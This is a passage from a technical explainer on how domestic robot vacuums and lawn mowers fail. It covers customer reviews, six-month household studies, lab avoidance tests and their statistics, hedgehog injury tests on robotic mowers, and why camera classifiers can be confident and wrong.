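Later work has looked for a better measure of how serious a failure seems to the customer. *Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025) applied sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a piece of writing is, to the 8,306 coded vacuum reviews. It used RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text. Sentiment scores can distinguish mild annoyance from fury in reviews with the same star rating. They are less reliable as a measure of danger, because a funny account of a disaster, such as Jesse Newton's, may score as milder than a furious one about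 a lost charging cable.

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measured perceived reliability through bets instead of asking people for their opinions. Participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, with different kinds of failure. After each video, they had to bet on either the robot's next success or a fair coin, and they lost $2 of their payment if they lost the bet. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it has more than a 50% chance of success.

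The researchers borrowed their types of failure from the study of human error. There, a slip usually means carrying out a sound plan badly, a lapse means forgetting a step, and a mistake means carrying out the wrong plan as intended. Slips and lapses greatly reduced participants' confidence in the robot, while mistakes reduced it the least. If the robot eventually succeeded, participants considered it reliable again, whatever had gone wrong.

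By those definitions, a vacuum that cleans through a soiled patch it has recorded as ordinary floor is making a mistake. It still drives smoothly, covers the floor and docks, so the failures that matter most here may be the ones that make owners least wary, especially after a few weeks of clean floors. This is only an inference from videos of a different task with $2 at stake, and owners may well remember a ruined carpet for longer. The inference is consistent with the five-star reviews that mention failures.

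### Who writes a review

Many buyers never write a review, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually cross, so the share of robots that fail could be higher or lower than 45%, which is a share of reviews. The figure is an even weaker guide to the failure rate per run, because one customer may write after two days and another after a year, and each review counts once no matter how often the robot got stuck.

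Honig and colleagues cite estimates that between 16% and 33% of reviews are fake. If a third of the reviews were fake praise that mentioned no failures, about 67% of the genuine reviews would describe failures. If that third were instead complaints invented by rivals, all reporting failures, the genuine figure would be about 18%. Neither extreme is likely, and fakes of opposite kinds would partly offset each other, but the range is wide enough that small differences between brands or years mean little.

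The reviews are also poor evidence for any figure about today's machines, because the collection ended in April 2020, when few household vacuums had a camera trained to recognise objects. Later models may suck up fewer socks, which laboratory scores can help to check, but they may also fail in ways that the 119 categories don't include, such as avoiding a harmless object. The reviews are still good evidence that ordinary customers met these failures often enough to write about them, and that spreading dirt was common enough to need its own category.

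### Six months with a Roomba

A review usually describes an owner's experience at one moment. Two research teams gave Roombas to households and kept going back for six months, so they could see what people did after something went wrong.

*Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) reports on 149 visits to 30 households around Atlanta. Before the robot arrived, the researchers asked people to mark on a plan of their home where they would run it. Every household marked the entire indoor area. People expected the robot to cope with small objects and changes of floor by itself, and one man said he would rather not use it if he had to pick up wires first.

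In the early weeks, robots broke a full-length mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture. The owners were fairly forgiving at this stage, because they thought the robot was still learning its way around. The researchers describe these Roombas as unable to map a house, so there was little for them to learn. Instead, the owners learned to fold up rugs, pick up clutter and block the robot's way with toy cars. Someone put a book under a lamp to keep the robot from getting stuck as it tried to climb the base. Others cut the tassels off a rug.

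Owners also gave the robot less to do. After six months, one household that had marked all three floors on its plan was running the Roomba only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. Many people cleaned one room at a time and routinely folded rugs and moved wires. The man who hadn't wanted to pick up wires stopped using the robot after a few trials because he had to clear the floor each time. Another household liked the cleaning but gave up after five months of technical failures.

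*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar study of nine households in Switzerland between March and October 2011. The researchers visited each home up to five times, conducted 44 interviews and asked people to keep cleaning diaries. One family bought covers for the cables of its television and games console. A 71-year-old woman cleared away stacks of magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years, because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them. She also kept it away from her Persian carpets in case it marked them.

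The clearest case is a 40-year-old man who lived alone. In the first days he often came home from work to find the robot stuck. Each time he worked out the cause and removed it, and after a week his flat was what the study calls "Roomba-safe". He still put the coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs before every run for the whole six months. His was one of the study's three successes, households that had made the robot part of their routine by the end. Another four used it now and then but wouldn't have bought it, and two had stopped using it.

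The bathroom accounted for 35% of ordinary vacuuming but only 2% of Roomba use, because people worried that wet spots might damage the robot. About a third of the 141 runs with usable times lasted no more than 15 minutes, because people tended to switch the robot off early. Some didn't like running it when they weren't home to watch it.

Both samples are small and somewhat unusual. The Swiss team recruited people who were interested in having a robot, and nearly half of the Atlanta households earned over $100,000 a year. Participants in both studies got the robot for free, so they may have been more patient with it than an Amazon customer, or quicker to abandon it. The studies are too small to measure rare accidents. The Swiss diaries recorded 193 cleaning activities with the robot. Even if each was an independent run and none had ended in a serious mess, the true rate could still be as high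 as about one run in 64 at the 95% confidence level. The studies do document well how much work people put into preventing failures, which star ratings hardly show.

### Rooms arranged for the robot

All this tidying turns an unstructured home into a partly structured one, which is some of what engineers do when they fence off a robot in a factory. It also changes what owners later report. Picking up cables makes the brush less likely to jam, so after a month an owner may truthfully write that the robot never gets stuck, even though it is no better at handling cables.

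Owners who refuse to tidy tend to stop using the robot, so people still using one after six months disproportionately have homes that suit it. Their reports will therefore understate how badly the same machine would do in an unprepared home. Tidying also prevents messes only while the household keeps to its routine. A visitor's phone charger or a puppy's first accident can bring back the hazard when nobody expects trouble anymore.

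Some owners adjust more than the furniture. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, by Schneiders, Kjeldskov and colleagues, studied 24 people in private households through interviews, tours of their technology and trial robots. According to Cameron and colleagues, this work showed that owners adjust the other digital devices and services around a robot to prevent breakdowns. Cameron and colleagues point out that a robot mower saves its owner from mowing but adds maintenance and the work of dealing with the robot's failures. They also discuss a proposal to design homes for robots from the start, so that a robot can observe and reach what it needs to.

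Owners can also make things worse. Honig and colleagues describe people taping over the cliff sensors so that a vacuum will cross a dark carpet. If this works, the sensors register a floor everywhere, including at the top of the stairs. The tape prevents a harmless false alarm but makes the robot almost certain to miss a real drop, and a later review might mention only that the robot fell.

Sung and colleagues expected such work to decline as robots learned to map a house and avoid obstacles. Many models now have mapping, which should have reduced the need to clean room by room, but floors and furniture still cause problems. *Inferior yet Transformative* (2024) reports that robot vacuums did worse than ordinary ones, or couldn't clean at all, on seven of nine kinds of surface, even though they seemed to raise people's standards of cleanliness. Zengin's Turkish study of how owners fit robot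 vacuums into their homes, *Ev Ortamında İç Mekan Bileşenlerine Yönelik Robot Süpürge Kullanıcılarının Müdahaleleri ve Beklentileri* (2026), still deals with furniture, carpets and thresholds, and how people improvise to get a robot past them.

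## Controlled tests of robot vacuums and lawn mowers

In a controlled test, a tester puts a known object on the floor, runs the robot a set number of times and counts how often the robot hits it. News stories and customer reviews leave out the total number of runs. Several review sites now test vacuums this way, partly to check manufacturers' claims that their robots recognise pet waste.

### The Roomba j7+ and its guarantee

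iRobot launched the Roomba j7+ in September 2021, five years after Jesse Newton lost his rug. It had a built-in camera and a program trained to recognise power cords and pet waste. The training required a library of photographs. Apartment Therapy reported that iRobot's library included both real waste and imitations moulded from Play-Doh, and that employees photographed their own pets' waste from different angles.

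The angles matter because a robot's camera is so low. The j7+ is 3.4 inches (8.6 cm) tall, according to the product-testing site Reviewed, so its camera sees a pile almost from the side, while a person with a phone usually looks down at it. The effect of the Play-Doh is harder to judge, because it let the company make any shape it liked, but a model can also learn features specific to modelling clay. A robot trained that way might do better on imitation waste than on real waste, and the review sites' tests also use imitation waste.

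The j7+ drove around any pile it recognised and sent the owner a photograph. iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that ran over a pet accident in its first year, and called this the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P. Colin Angle, then chief executive, said the promise was meant to show the company's confidence that "we have this one under control".

The promise is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems. The cheapest j7+ cost $650, so if one buyer in 50 had claimed a replacement, iRobot would have spent at most $13 per robot sold, which is little for so much publicity. The promise also didn't cover damage to carpets. And a guarantee depends on the company behind it. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, BGR notes, and its manufacturer, Picea, bought it the following month.

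### Fake waste, socks and cords

RTINGS.com added an avoidance test in April 2025. The robot starts from a dock in a room with carpet over half the floor. As Lanctot describes it, the bare half holds a pair of shoes, a flat sock, a loosely coiled extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a small pile of fake waste. The carpet holds more shoes, another sock, a USB charging cord and a second pile. These nine objects are in the same places for every robot. If the robot gets stuck, the tester gives it a chance to free itself. Any contact with the waste, however brief, counts as needing human help, and the tester removes the pile at once.

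The score combines the share of objects that the robot avoids with how often a person has to step in. Results on bare floor make up 56% of the score, results on carpet make up 40%, and a bonus for always avoiding waste makes up the last 4%. If the points scale directly with these rates, a robot that avoids everything except the pile of waste on the bare floor loses a fifth of the 56% and the whole bonus, but still gets about 85% of the points. Someone with a puppy should therefore look at the separate result for waste before the overall score.

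RTINGS runs the test three times and scores only the worst run. When the test was new, Jakab (2025) wrote in *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog* that testers collated all three. Scoring the worst run makes occasional failures more visible than averaging would, since a robot that hits the waste on a fifth of its runs has a 49% chance of hitting it at least once in three.

The technology site CNET averages the results of three runs. Its course, described in Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*, has six obstacles: a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock and fake waste in three positions. One pile sits in the middle of the room, where the robot can pass on any side. Another sits in a corner, so a robot that avoids it has to leave the corner dirty. The robot can approach the third from a range of 180 degrees, as it could with a pile against a wall.

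Vacuum Wars, a review channel that buys its robots at retail, uses 24 objects to test obstacle avoidance, including cords, shoes, fabric, toys and fake waste. It also runs a "torture test" with many of them in the room at once, according to Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026*. Smaller sites use simpler courses, such as Modern Castle's, which has a mug, a shoe, a cord and fake waste.

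### Seven robots that avoided nothing

CNET rebuilt its tests in late 2025 and compared 24 models. Seven of them avoided none of the six obstacles. The 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertised "advanced AI algorithms that achieve perfect obstacle avoidance", was one of the seven and also ran over the cord of its base station.

The number of obstacles avoided out of six doesn't show how bad each hit was. The SwitchBot S20 tied for the best result by avoiding five, but the waste it hit wrapped around its wheel. For the owner, that is worse than nudging a toy, a sock and a cord. CNET records such cases separately as critical failures, where the tester has to stop the run. Kumar's *Best Robot Vacuums*, CNET's buying guide, reports two for the Roomba 205, which got waste wrapped around its wheel and sucked in a sock. It avoided only the waste in the corner, which a robot might also miss because it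 cleans corners badly.

In any avoidance test, a robot that never goes near an object gets the same mark as one that recognised it and turned away. Testers can partly guard against this by also scoring how well the robot cleans the floor beside the object. TechGearLab's *How We Test* describes giving points for avoiding two sizes of fake waste and for how closely and thoroughly the robot cleans around them.

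### Cleaning well and avoiding well

Techwalla reports that, in CNET's results, the robots that clean best tend to be the worst at avoiding obstacles. Kumar's guide gives full figures for six recommended models. Pickup is the share of scattered sand that the robot removed, averaged over hardwood and two kinds of carpet. Coverage is the share of the test room's floor that it visited.

| Robot | Sand pickup | Coverage | Obstacles avoided, of 6 |
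|---|---|---|---|
| Mova Z60 Ultra Roller Complete | 65.1% | 80.8% | 3 |
| Dreame X50 Ultra | 58.6% | 83.8% | 3 |
| Roomba 205 DustCompactor | 52.6% | 82.4% | 1 |
| Yeedi S16 Plus | 51.5% | 76.2% | 2 |
| Yeedi M14 Plus | 50.0% | 71.2% | 5 |
| Eufy E28 | 44.5% | 70.0% | 5 |

(Techwalla attributes the top pickup score to a different Mova model, the V50, and Kumar's own guide is the better authority.)

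The trade-off between pickup and obstacle avoidance is weak here, with a correlation of about −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would be none. Adding the Dreame D10S Ultra, which Techwalla mentions as an exception with 62.3% pickup and four obstacles avoided, weakens the correlation to −0.23. The Mova had the highest pickup of all 24 models and still avoided three obstacles, in a group where seven avoided none, although Techwalla writes that the best cleaners clustered near the bottom on avoidance.

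Kumar's list may exaggerate the trade-off between cleaning and avoiding obstacles because it includes only recommended robots. A robot that does neither well is unlikely to be recommended, and leaving such robots out makes the two skills look more opposed than they are. The full set of 24 is less prone to this bias.

The usual explanation for the trade-off between cleaning and avoidance isn't entirely convincing either, because slow movement may help with both. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher, told CNET that strong cleaning needs high suction, fast movement and close contact with the floor, while avoidance needs slower movement, distance and frequent sensor checks. But Kumar credits the Mova's slow pace with helping it draw sand out of carpet, and a slow robot also has more time to recognise a sock. There is more direct evidence of a trade-off in another vacuum, the Noesis Florio, whose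 app warns that its pet-hair mode "may reduce the robot's obstacle avoidance capability". The designers of that machine, at least, knowingly gave up some avoidance for cleaning.

The evidence for a trade-off with obstacle avoidance is much stronger for floor coverage. Across the six models, the correlation between coverage and obstacles avoided is about −0.77, and the two best avoiders covered the least floor. Six robots are too few to confirm a trade-off, but wide gaps left around objects would explain it. In RTINGS' *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* (2026), the Dyson reliably avoided pet waste on bare floor and carpet, which the Dreame Aqua10 Ultra Roller, the stronger cleaner, did not always do. But the Dyson skipped the floor under chairs and coat racks that other robots try to reach.

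A cautious robot can avoid the mess it is meant to clean. TechRadar's *DJI Romo P vs Roborock Saros 10R* reports that the Romo P steered around a large dollop of ketchup testers had put down for it to mop. The reviewers counted this in the robot's favour because it kept the ketchup from spreading, but the ketchup was still on the floor. How much floor a robot should leave uncleaned depends on how bad a collision would be, and a smeared rug is far worse than a strip of dust.

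### A perfect score in another laboratory

In Vacuum Wars' 2026 ranking, the Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24 objects, and four other robots avoided 23. Several of these robots also cleaned carpet well. The S2 removed 87% of the sand embedded in a carpet, the Mova V70 removed 92%, and the Narwal Freo 20 removed 93%. A robot can therefore be good at both tasks, but some models are good at only one. The Roborock Qrevo Edge S5A tied Vacuum Wars' record of 96% for deep carpet cleaning but was weak at avoiding obstacles.

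Much of the contrast with CNET comes from comparing Vacuum Wars' best robots with CNET's worst. Vacuum Wars has tested more than 205 robots, according to *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026*, and its avoidance ranking shows the top five. CNET's seven zeros are the lowest scores in a batch of 24. At least one robot, the Eufy E28, did well in both laboratories' tests. It avoided five of CNET's six obstacles, and Vacuum Wars gave it 4.80 for avoidance, compared with an average of 3.44.

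CNET and Vacuum Wars do disagree about the 3i S10 Ultra. In Vacuum Wars' *3i S10 Ultra Review*, it scored 16 for avoidance against an average of 17, and the reviewer wrote that it navigated around obstacles very well. If that 16 means 16 objects out of 24, the robot avoided two-thirds of them. If it had the same chance of avoiding each of CNET's six obstacles, independently of the others, it would hit all six only about once in 700 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the CNET result.

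The choice of objects is a more likely explanation. Half of CNET's obstacles were fake waste, so a robot that struggles with low, soft piles would lose three of the six points, while the same weakness would matter less on a course with plenty of shoes and toys. The lighting and floor also differed, and the software may have too, since manufacturers can update it between tests. Neither laboratory has published a comparison showing which of these differences mattered most for the S10 Ultra.

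Vacuum Wars warns that no robot will avoid every object every time, and that a high score does not make it safe to leave pet waste on the floor before a run.

### What 24 clean trials prove

If a robot hits each object with probability p and the trials are independent, its chance of completing 24 trials without a hit is (1 − p)^24. The largest p compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117.

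A robot that hits almost 12% of objects would thus still get a perfect score one time in 20. In a home where the robot met waste ten times a year, a 12% failure rate would give about a 71% chance of at least one mess. The perfect score is just as compatible with a robot that never hits anything. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester would need 299 trials without a hit. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials, which gives 12.5% for 24.)

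By the same method, a robot that hits one object in 24 could have a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The ranges for scores of 24 and 23 overlap so much that the order of the top robots may well be luck. Picking the winner from a long list adds to the problem. Among 20 equally good robots that each hit 5% of objects on average, about six would avoid all 24 in any one test and rank first.

The 12% limit also applies to the average over all 24 objects, not to waste alone. RTINGS uses two piles of waste and three runs, so a robot that avoids waste every time has passed only six trials, and its failure rate could still be as high as 39%. CNET uses three positions and three runs, which gives nine trials and a limit of 28%.

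All these limits are too optimistic because trials in one room aren't independent. The robot meets the same floor, lamps and objects each time, so whatever helps it on one trial tends to help it on the next. A robot might always recognise a brown pile on a pale floor but never on a dark patterned carpet. It would get a perfect score in a test room with a pale floor, whether after 24 trials or 2,400, and then fail the first time it met a pile on that carpet. Vacuum Wars lists patterned carpet and objects that blend into the floor among the conditions that are hard for cameras.

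Statisticians often allow for this by replacing the number of trials with a smaller effective number. For n trials in one room, with a correlation of r between any two of them, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r were only 0.1, 24 trials would count as about seven independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 12% to about 34%. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for these test rooms. Under this formula, a tester with time for 24 more trials would learn more by running them in a second room than by repeating the first.

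### When the mop spreads the mess

An avoidance score doesn't measure what a robot does after first contact, although the damage depends on it. In July 2026, RTINGS began to measure part of that behavior. Testers dry a stain onto the floor, run the robot over it at its highest water setting and photograph the surrounding clean floor between passes (Sher, 2026, *Test Bench 1.1 Changelog*). The score is the average contamination across all passes, so a mop that spreads the stain first and cleans it up later still loses points.

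Counting every pass makes sense because a robot at home may not return to a spot often enough to clean up what it has spread. Another test in the same update measures how much of the stain the mop removes per pass. Early passes mostly wet and loosen the residue, and by the third the stronger mops have removed a good part of it. A robot that crosses a stain only once could therefore wet it without removing much.

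This is a rare test of a side effect. It doesn't show what would happen with dog waste, which also gets into the brushes and wheels, or whether the robot would notice the smear. The Dyson detects stains and scrubs them repeatedly, but RTINGS found that it doesn't go back to check whether a stain has gone.

### Robot mowers and dead hedgehogs

Robot lawn mowers face much the same problem as vacuums, but their blades can injure animals. European hedgehogs are active at night, when some owners run their mowers, and often stand still when something approaches. Biologists who study hedgehogs have tested the mowers more systematically than most reviewers test vacuums.

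In August and September 2020, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 robotic mower models at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They used four sizes of animal, from dependent juveniles to large adults, and placed them lying with their backs to the mower, lying with their bellies to it, or standing facing it. The mower usually started 3 m away, so that it reached full speed with its blades turning. They ran 12 tests per model, or 216 in all.

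The researchers graded each result by what the mower did and how badly it damaged the animal:

- 0: it turned away without touching the hedgehog.
- 1: it nudged the hedgehog, then turned away.
- 2: it flipped or partly lifted the hedgehog, then turned away.
- 3: it drove onto the hedgehog without breaking the skin.
- 4: it drove onto the hedgehog and the blades injured it.

No mower scored a 0 in any test. All the mowers had to touch an animal to detect it, and none detected a juvenile weighing less than 200 g. In 36 tests the mower passed over a juvenile too small for the blades to reach, and the researchers counted these separately. Of the other 180 tests, 107 ended with a nudge or a flip, 28 with the mower on top of the animal but no broken skin, and 45 with an injury. The injuries ranged from small punctures to disembowelment.

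For some models, detecting the hedgehog by touch was enough to protect it. The Gardena Sileno Life turned away after contact in all ten of its counted tests. The Stiga Autoclip 530 SG and the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 each drove onto the hedgehog in all nine of their counted tests, but the Stiga injured it in two and the Honda in eight. The two mowers were equally bad at recognising the obstacle in time but differed in what happened next, when a mower's lift or tilt sensors should stop the blades.

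The mowers with expensive sensors also had to touch the hedgehog before they detected it. Four had ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound, and one, the Robomow RS635 PRO, had a camera. The Robomow injured the hedgehog in three of 11 counted tests. A single camera mower from 2020 is poor evidence about cameras in general.

### Live hedgehogs, and a second round of tests

Tests on dead hedgehogs can't show whether a live one would run away. Hedgehogs can reach 50 m a minute, and Husqvarna's mowers have top speeds of between 21 and 39 m a minute, so a live animal could often escape if it tried. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested how 50 rescued hedgehogs reacted when placed in front of a mower with its blades removed. Staff stopped the mower half a metre from each animal, or one metre for the first ten, and kept the mower on a rope in case the controls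 failed.

The hedgehogs reacted in seven ways. The most common reaction, in 43% of cases, was to stand with the snout tucked inwards. The hedgehogs were generally more cautious at the second encounter. This fits the researchers' earlier suggestion that a hedgehog might learn from a harmless bump, but the second encounter immediately followed the first, and a dangerous mower might kill a hedgehog at the first encounter.

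The same group used these observations to choose six positions for new tests on dead hedgehogs, reported in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023). They couldn't reproduce the tucked snout because a dead animal's head wouldn't stay in place, so they used an ordinary standing position instead. They tested 19 models, most of them in a hall at Husqvarna's headquarters in Sweden. Husqvarna and STIHL were the only manufacturers to supply mowers when asked. Husqvarna's role as host is a reason for some caution, though the researchers filmed the tests and published the full data.

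Again, the mowers had to touch the hedgehog to detect it, except in one test, where a mower turned away before contact and received the study's only score of 0. When the researchers repeated the test, the mower drove over the hedgehog. They suspect that the first time it had detected something larger in the background, perhaps the camera filming the test. Without the repeat, the first test would have counted as evidence that a mower can detect a hedgehog at a distance.

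Seven of the 19 mowers had ultrasonic sensors or radar, but none had a camera. The results therefore apply to mowers that rely mainly on touch, not to later models with cameras and trained recognition programs. The researchers found that new designs generally did less harm than those in the first study.

The two studies differ on which features make a mower safer. In the first, mowers whose blades fold away when they hit something hard injured the hedgehog in 14% of counted tests, compared with 54% for mowers with fixed blades. Front-wheel drive and a protective plate under the blades also seemed to help. The second study found no clear effect of any feature. It included only two mowers with fixed blades, which made an effect of blade type hard to detect, but it also used a better statistical method. The first study treated all 180 tests as independent, although they came from only 18 machines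 and ten tests of one mower mostly give information about that mower. The second allowed for differences in risk between models. Folding blades may well be safer, but the first study's very small p-values overstate the evidence.

### Sixty trials for a safety label

Rasmussen and colleagues also estimated how many tests each mower model would need. They simulated 250 sets of results for each of several sample sizes, from 25 to 150 trials per model, and measured how precisely each set estimated the risk of injury. Precision improved quickly up to about 50 trials and more slowly after that. Their own studies had roughly ten trials per model, so the Gardena's clean record in ten tests is encouraging but inconclusive. By the calculation used above for vacuums, it could still drive onto a hedgehog in up to 26% of encounters like those tested.

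The proposed standard safety test uses two sizes of dummy hedgehog because size affected the results. The risk of injury rose with the animal's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, so a mower that stops for an adult may still injure a juvenile. Each dummy would go through 60 trials, 20 in each of three positions. A mower could be labelled safe for hedgehogs only if every trial scored 0, 1 or 2, and a single 4 would fail it outright.

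A mower that passed all 120 trials could still have a true rate of driving onto the dummy of up to 2.5%, if the trials were independent. All the trials would use the same coconut mat and a stationary dummy. A mower could also earn the label without detecting a hedgehog before touching it, because a nudge or a flip counts as safe. For mowers already in use, the researchers advise checking the lawn first and mowing only in daylight, when most hedgehogs are asleep.

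## Why a robot can be confident and wrong

Avoidance tests count how often a robot hits a pile of waste, but two robots can hit the same pile for different reasons. One may have a camera model whose list of classes doesn't include waste. The other may detect a small chance of waste and drive on because its program has no figure for how much harm a mistake would do. A robot's goal may also not include keeping the rug clean, or it may have no sensor for the damage it is doing. Fixing one of these faults often doesn't fix the others.

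### A classifier has to pick something

The camera model in a vacuum typically ends with a raw score for each class in its training data. A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sₖ is the score for class k, n is the number of classes, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. Suppose a model with three classes scores a patch of carpet 4 for floor, 1 for sock and 0 for cable. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The confidence in "floor" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%, while sock gets just under 5% and cable just under 2%.

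That 94% is calculated as if the patch must be one of the three classes. If it is dog waste, all three answers are wrong, but the formula still divides 100% among them. Softmax also discards information about how well each class fits, because only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94%, even if they are low because the patch resembled nothing in the training data.

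Makers can add a class for pet waste, as iRobot did for the j7+, but the robot can still misidentify objects that have no class, such as a burst water balloon or a sleeping hamster. A catch-all "other" class also needs example photos, and nobody can photograph everything that might turn up on a floor.

### Far from the training photographs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very common type of network, the scores favor one answer more strongly instead of evening out when the model meets something very unlike its training data.

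A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and have no dents. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing score's lead over the others keeps increasing, so softmax pushes the confidence in that class towards 100%. In the vacuum example, doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 94% to 99.7%. The theorem covers almost every starting input, as long as no two classes' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region. Such a match would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

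The theorem doesn't directly apply to a household camera, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely. The paper's experiments are more relevant. Hein and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on new photographs of the animals and vehicles. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

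The researchers also tried a fix. During training, they fed the model images of noise, altered to raise its confidence as far as possible, and penalised any confident answer. Average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26%, and accuracy on familiar photographs didn't suffer. But average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other kinds of objects. A vacuum's problem is closer to this second case, because a photograph of a pile on the carpet is ordinary but shows an object missing from the training data.

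Distribution shift can also come from a new carpet or a darker hallway. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that a system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly while estimating that it is performing well. The paper illustrates several kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In its example of this kind, the robot encounters a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

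A standard statistical correction for some shifts is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new setting. If patterned rugs make up 1% of the training photographs and 20% of a customer's floor, each of those photographs counts 20 times. This can't help if the training set contains no patterned rugs, because there is nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the same image has the same correct label everywhere, but a brown smear might usually be chocolate in a home with a toddler and waste in a home with a puppy. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without labelled examples from the new setting, so it can fail without warning.

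### What calibration promises

Calibration is the match between a robot's confidence and how often it is right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the ideal as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the robot's stated confidence and Y is 1 if it succeeds. For example, the robot should succeed on 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping trials by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups.

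Calibration therefore depends on the particular set of trials, so a model that is calibrated in a manufacturer's test homes may not be calibrated in a customer's home.

Well-calibrated confidence can also fail to warn of a mistake. If a robot ruins a rug on 1% of its runs and reports 99% confidence before every run, its calibration is perfect, but the owner can't tell which run will ruin the rug. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in simulated tests of robot arms. A predictor that always gave the average success rate had a calibration error of 0.017, lower than the 0.062 of their own method. But it scored only 0.5 at separating failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their method scored 0.876.

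### Confidence during a task

Both teams studied vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Zollo and Zemel tested four of them on simulated household tasks, measuring each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen movement. In the models they followed through whole tasks, calibration improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. This suggests checking confidence after the camera has had a clear view of the scene but before the arm touches anything. In one run, confidence fell sharply before the arm knocked over a wine bottle, so an alarm could have stopped it in time. In another, confidence dipped below the alarm level during a successful grasp.

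They also reworded each instruction 20 ways, for example replacing "pick up the coffee cup" with "grab the mug", and averaged the confidence over the versions. For one model, OpenVLA, this cut calibration error by up to about 40%. The gain may be less useful than it sounds, because when Huang and colleagues tested the same technique, its final scores bunched close to the average success rate, much like the constant guess. It also took 713 milliseconds per reading, compared with 65 for Huang and colleagues' own method.

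Their own method estimates how familiar the robot's current situation is. They assign a random label of +1 or −1 to every moment in a set of successful demonstrations and train a small network to predict the labels. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its label, so the square of its output is 1. If a situation occurs n times, each with its own random label, the best prediction is the average of those labels, and its expected square is 1/n. A large squared output therefore marks an unfamiliar situation. A second step, fitted to runs known to have succeeded or failed, converts this value into a probability of success.

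This worked well in simulation, even with changed objects, lighting and camera positions. But the researchers refitted the second step for each changed setting using runs whose outcomes they knew, which a vacuum in a new home wouldn't have. Some lighting changes apparently still produced a few very confident failures.

The results on a real arm are weaker. In 151 trials, the arm tried to put a cup on a table (48 successes in 50), put a toy duck into a cooker (43 in 53) or fold a towel (24 in 48). For the towel, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.25 that guessing 50% every time would have scored. For the cup, the gap was 0.053, while guessing 96% every time would have scored 0.038. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method remains informative on real hardware, but these figures don't show that it could identify the failures.

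### Three hours of scrubbing or a one-minute detour

Even a reliable probability has to lead to a sensible action. The simplest rule is to act on the most likely class, so that the robot drives on whenever "floor" beats "waste". This treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that driving through waste costs the owner 180 minutes of cleaning, about what Jesse Newton spent, and that a needless detour costs one minute of sweeping by hand. If p is the probability of waste, driving on costs 180p minutes on average, and steering away costs 1 − p. Steering away is cheaper when

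180p > 1 − p, or p > 1/181, which is about 0.6%.

A robot that gives a patch a 99% chance of being clean floor and a 1% chance of being waste should go around it, because driving through waste is so much worse than needlessly avoiding clean floor. If the robot simply chose the more likely of the two classes, it would go around only when the chance of waste was above 50%, a threshold about 90 times too high.

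Makers still have reasons to set the threshold well above 0.6%. Suppose there is waste on the floor on one run in 100, and a robot without a detector always hits it. The lost time averages 1.8 minutes per run, so even a detector that caught every pile would save time only if it caused fewer than 1.8 needless detours per run. If the robot passes 50 small objects and dark patches on each run, it must mistake fewer than about 3.6% of them for waste. In a home without pets, detours around supposed waste only lose time.

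With perfectly calibrated probabilities, the 0.6% threshold would solve this on its own, because the patches above it would contain enough real waste to justify the detours. But a softmax score of 0.006 may not correspond to a 0.6% probability, and calibration is very hard to check at such low values. Among 1,000 patches, a true probability of 0.3% means about three piles and 0.9% means about nine, so a maker needs a great many labelled photographs to tell whether the true probability is above or below the threshold.

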